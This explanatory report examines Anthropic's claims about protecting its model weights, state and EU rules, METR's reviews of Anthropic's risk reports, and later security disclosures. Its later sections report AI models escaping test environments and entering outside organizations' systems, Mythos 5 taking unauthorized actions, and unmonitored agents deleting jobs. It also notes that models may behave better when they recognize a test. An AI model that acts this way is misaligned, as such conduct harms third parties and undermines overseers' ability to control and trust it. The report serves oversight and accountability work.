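| California SB 53 | No, it holds companies to the framework they publish | Penalties for breaking the framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | No, it also relies on published frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently not | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
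| EU code of practice | Partly, by naming attackers that the security goal must cover | A duty to address insiders, under the eye of a regulator |

The European duty to address insiders covers more than ASL-3, which excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic could comply by setting a broader goal for European purposes than the one in its own policy, or by arguing that its controls on employees with access are adequate even though it makes no promise about them under ASL-3. Signatories give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore learn before the public does which thieves each company has committed to stopping.

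## What have outside reviews and later disclosures shown?

Outsiders cannot freely inspect the systems that hold a company's model weights. Since May 2025, they have learned mostly from reviews that companies invited and failures that companies disclosed. Many of these reviews and disclosures concern Anthropic. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026 and found that one did not adequately support its conclusion. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the biological filters it had announced with ASL-3 had been off in one large channel for eleven months.

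### What each kind of check can establish

Stein-Perlman, who criticized the companies for offering so little evidence, conceded that even a willing company can't easily prove how secure it is. To prove that its weights are safe, it would have to show that no usable route to them exists, including routes nobody has thought of. A flaw in a model's misuse filter is easier to demonstrate, because someone who breaks the filter can show the dangerous answer.

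If a company hires ten teams to steal its weights and all ten fail, the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26% per attempt. At a 26% success rate, all ten teams would still fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out rates above 5% would take about 60 failed attempts. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the hired teams are as good as real thieves. A single success is much more informative because it proves that a route exists.

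Companies have several other ways to support a claim.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The company follows general security practices | Whether those practices stop the thieves that a tier covers |
| Confidential audit | Particular controls exist and staff follow them | What the auditor found, unless the company publishes it |
| Penetration test | One team did or did not get in, under agreed rules | Whether a better team, or one with an insider's help, would succeed |
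| Review of an unredacted report | The company's conclusions follow from its evidence, and the redactions hide nothing that changes them | Whether the evidence is true and complete |
| Staff reporting channel | Weaknesses that only people inside can see | Problems that staff don't notice, or that break no promise |
| Review of compliance with the policy | The company followed its own procedures | Whether the protections work |

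Confidential auditors can find out what outsiders most want to know, such as how many people can copy the weights and how often staff bypass a rule, but the public learns only what the company discloses.

The value of a penetration test depends on its rules. A team that has two weeks and may not approach employees is a poor stand-in for a criminal gang with a year and a budget for bribes. A published result would need to include the target, the time allowed, the access the testers started with and how far they got to be useful to outsiders. A company could publish all of that after fixing the weaknesses without helping thieves much.

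Employees can notice shortcuts and exemptions that an auditor wouldn't think to ask about. But they can report a broken promise only if the company made one, and Anthropic's 2025 footnote removed the promise most relevant to employees with access to the model weights.

Governments could also provide testers. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic describes giving American and British government institutes ongoing access to test its systems, and credits them with deep expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. That work concerns misuse, but people with this background would also be well suited to testing whether model weights can be stolen.

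### METR's reviews

For a pilot risk report covering the summer of 2025, Anthropic showed METR all the text it had redacted from the public version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). This lets an outsider tell readers whether the missing passages matter without revealing them.

In early 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* assessed Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) received an unredacted version and other materials, and agreed with that rating.

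METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but it found several weak steps in the reasoning. Its main disagreement was over tests of whether the model had harmful goals. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and METR thought this might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

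METR (2026) was harsher about the section of the February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research was very low. METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

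METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public material METR used. Anthropic supplied an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the survey questions with details of how it followed up with participants. METR also used five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the sabotage report. A reader without such material would have had little chance of catching the miscounted answer.

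METR also reviewed two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report, one on automated research and the other on misalignment, meaning models acting on goals or reasoning their developer would reject. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight".

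Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. That is reassuring about this review, but readers would never have seen one that Anthropic vetoed. Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

None of these reviews assesses how well Anthropic protects its weights from thieves. METR's review of the sabotage report comes closest, because the report has an appendix on weight security and METR presumably saw any text Anthropic had redacted there. But Anthropic limited the report to threats caused largely by a model's own actions and excluded those in which deliberate harm by people plays a central role. Weight security matters to it mainly because a model might copy itself out of the company. METR's summary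 covers the clarity of the evidence, the rigor of the analysis, its disagreements and its recommendations, and does not mention theft.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes weight security in its misalignment section as one of several barriers that could stop a model. The fuller account is in a separate appendix, outside both sections that METR reviewed. METR's public work therefore does not assess the appendices that matter most to the ASL-3 claim. It also does not replace the yearly compliance review that Anthropic's policy calls for, because METR judged arguments about risk, not whether the company had followed its procedures.

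Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not. He thought it should at least ask for one next time. The Trust could specifically ask for a review of the weight-security appendix by a security specialist with access to the unredacted text.

In an unusual internal check, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented or left out what the company knew. According to The Next Web, Claude took 24 minutes and called the section under review candid and largely faithful, but also "more reassuring than the full record supports". It objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that could have been described more abstractly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published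 them. Claude could compare the report with internal records, which METR's reviewers in October could not, but it is not an independent reviewer because Anthropic built it.

### How Anthropic's account of weight security changed

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) contains about two pages on weight security. It repeats the aim and exclusions from May 2025 but gives a new reason for excluding insiders with access.

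In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that protection against employees with access was unwarranted because it would do little about the dangers that ASL-3 addresses. In February 2026, it wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of attack "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic thus first described protection against insiders as unnecessary and later acknowledged that it didn't have protection against sophisticated ones.

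The February wording supports part of Greenblatt's suspicion. If Anthropic could not defend against employees with access in February 2026, it probably also fell short in May 2025 of a strict reading of the old footnote, which covered most insider risk. This is not proof, because Anthropic made the statement about insiders and states together and may have had temporary measures in place when it changed the footnote. Still, Anthropic's later explanation fits better than its original one with the view that it narrowed the standard to match its actual security.

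The February report also adds to the confusion over who counts as an insider. One appendix excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to systems that process the weights. The next defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access or can request temporary access. An unskilled employee who can request access is therefore excluded under the second appendix but arguably not under the first. Neither appendix explains whether cloud companies' staff count as insiders, although Karnofsky had told Habryka three months earlier that he would push for a clearer text.

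The May 2025 report described four controls. The February 2026 report lists ten, in less detail, including three of those four: egress limits, two-party control and allowlisting. The fourth, change management, is not listed, though Anthropic calls the ten "notable" controls and doesn't claim the list is complete. Some entries are more specific than before. Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which gives an intruder less time to use stolen credentials. Systems that hold weights accept only approved devices that Anthropic manages. Sensitive operations must also come from approved network locations, so a stolen login token is useless on a thief's own computer.

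Another control uses the cloud companies' policy-enforcement tools to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. It should help against a careless engineer or an outside intruder, but it is less useful against the dishonest cloud executive Habryka describes, whose company runs the tools.

The February appendix gives less evidence of whether the controls work than Anthropic gave in May 2025, when it reported a staffing figure, four certificates and an audit of the initial design. The appendix contains no staffing figure, audit finding or test result. Anthropic wrote only that it had "attempted to broadly align" its program with general standards such as ISO 27001. It no longer calls its egress limits preliminary, but it still doesn't give the permitted rate.

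According to ai.rud.is, by August Anthropic was listing the same ten controls but had redacted caveats on six, without identifying which. The public version in February had marked a redaction only on two-party control. The extra redactions could mean that Anthropic had found more weaknesses or had described known ones more fully for readers with access to the unredacted version. A caveat may also be minor, but a reader can no longer assume that a control on the list applies everywhere.

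| | May 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable model discussed | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Model 2", for internal use only |
| Why insiders with access are out of scope | Guarding against them would do little about the main dangers | It would take more security than Anthropic had achieved | No leading developer meets that bar, including Anthropic |
| Controls described | Four in detail, out of more than 100 | Ten, briefly | The same ten |
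| Marked redactions in the list of ten | Not applicable | One control | Six controls |

In August, Anthropic gave reasons besides the growing number of data centers to expect the problem to get harder. It thought models were improving faster than defenses, so determined attackers would become too sophisticated for it to stop reliably. It was also closing off other ways to get at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly, which made stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

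Mowshowitz called the appendix "No good". He thought the theft of Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, would be extremely bad, and he objected that Anthropic still treated states as out of scope. ASL-3 was a response to a model that might help people make known biological weapons. By August 2026, Anthropic was also using it to protect a model whose main value to a thief might be speeding up AI research. Greenblatt had warned about this when Anthropic changed the footnote.

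### Eleven months without the biological filters

Anthropic pays outside firms whose workers talk with its models and rate the answers, and it uses the results in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. The Next Web, quoting the August Risk Report, said about 50,000 people had access and there were about 133 million exchanges. Most of these workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

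The cause was a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic's reviewers never received the alerts that the classifiers would have raised. The outside firms vetted the workers, and Anthropic admitted that many of these firms could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors". The label apparently refers to individuals and small groups with limited resources who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, the people ASL-3 was supposed to stop.

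In its February report, Anthropic listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its ASL-3 protections. At the time, tens of thousands of people had what amounted to an exemption without being vetted by Anthropic. In August, it acknowledged that the February report had not considered the human feedback platforms. It raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

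After the gap ended, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything the human users had written during it. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which workers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

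The check was weakest for red-teaming transcripts, where Anthropic thought an attacker would most likely have hidden. It wrote in a footnote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the firms, and that a red-teaming role would have given them cover. Staff read only 30 of what appear to be 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. A random sample of that size would have missed a single case of real misuse 92% of the time, and all of ten cases about 43% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have been a modest task for a company of Anthropic's size.

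Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk. It argues that most of the conversations were short and that a weapon-maker would need repeated help over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people average 2,660 each, so many workers could have returned repeatedly. Mowshowitz doubted the argument because an attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer. The best reason to think that little harm resulted is that few people try to make such weapons and the review found no sign of anyone doing so.

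The failure was in the Deployment Standard, the half of ASL-3 that deals with misuse. The contractors were talking to the models rather than handling the weights, so the gap is not evidence that Anthropic's claim about theft was false. But it does show that a company can declare a standard in force when it has designed real safeguards but not put them everywhere they are needed. On the day Anthropic announced both standards, this channel had no working filters, and the executives who accepted the case for compliance presumably didn't know.

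A similar mistake could affect the weights. Two-party control does not protect a research copy that nobody remembered to include, and an egress limit fails if a single server still has an exemption from an old project. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. An audit starting with a complete inventory of copies and exits would be more useful against this kind of error than another description of the controls.

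Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the failure and correcting its earlier risk rating. It said it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap. The Next Web noted that, as of August, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### Other incidents since May 2025

Several other disclosures concern unauthorized access or weak isolation. None is a reported theft of model weights.

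| Incident | What was exposed or affected | Bearing on claims about weight security |
|---|---|---|
| xAI published users' conversations with Grok (reported August 2025) | Conversations | Weak evidence about how careful the company is in general |
| Contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models (April 2026) | Use of the models, but no weights or customer data | Control of access was weak at a supplier |
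| OpenAI's models broke out of a test (disclosed July 2026) | Parts of OpenAI's research systems, and systems at Hugging Face | Isolation inside the company could fail |
| Claude models got out of tests (disclosed July 2026) | The systems of three outside organizations | Isolation at a testing partner failed |
| Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a British government test (July 2026) | Real targets on the internet | Little, because the testers had given it internet access |
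| AI agents ran without monitoring at Anthropic (disclosed August 2026) | Jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources | Monitoring did not cover everything near valuable assets |

Google DeepMind does not appear in the table. That could reflect better security or less disclosure, and a reader can't tell which.

The incident that came closest to a theft involved workers at data-labeling firms, who exploited a flaw in a platform to get an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable without biological filters for about two of them. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of a tip from an outsider.

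Nobody took weights, but Mowshowitz worried mainly that someone might have used the access for distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers. This gives a rival some of the model's abilities without its weights. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attempt as successful if it collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the other model at high-risk tasks. Two-party control and egress limits on the weights don't prevent distillation, so a company could meet every commitment in its security tier and still lose part of what makes the weights valuable.

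The escapes from testing are harder to interpret. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from a partner's test environment and entered the systems of three organizations. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet, all built by the same partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security" and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

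These models were leaving a test and did not break into the systems where Anthropic keeps its weights. But the misconfiguration was at an outside partner, and the people who obtained the key worked for outside vendors. Anthropic's promise about weight security also depends on partners, especially cloud companies. The incidents show that Anthropic did not always know how a partner had set things up. They don't show that Amazon, Google or Microsoft is careless, since all three have far more security experience than a data-labeling firm.

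Anthropic was also slow to notice. The earliest escape happened in April 2026, but the company began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the problem. An outsider's tip had exposed the stolen key. Anthropic discovered the unmonitored agents only because one of them deleted many jobs, apparently by mistake. The company had no monitoring record to confirm what that agent had been trying to do. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

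This record makes the lack of any reported weight theft less reassuring. If, to use invented numbers, a company has a 4% chance per year of having its weights stolen and would detect and disclose half of such thefts, then after a year without a disclosure there is still about a 2% chance that a theft took place. Theft of weights may be easier to detect than theft of conversations, because a transfer of several terabytes is conspicuous and Anthropic has controls designed to catch it. But a company that detected a theft might not disclose it, because California's deadline for reporting incidents does not cover every theft of weights.
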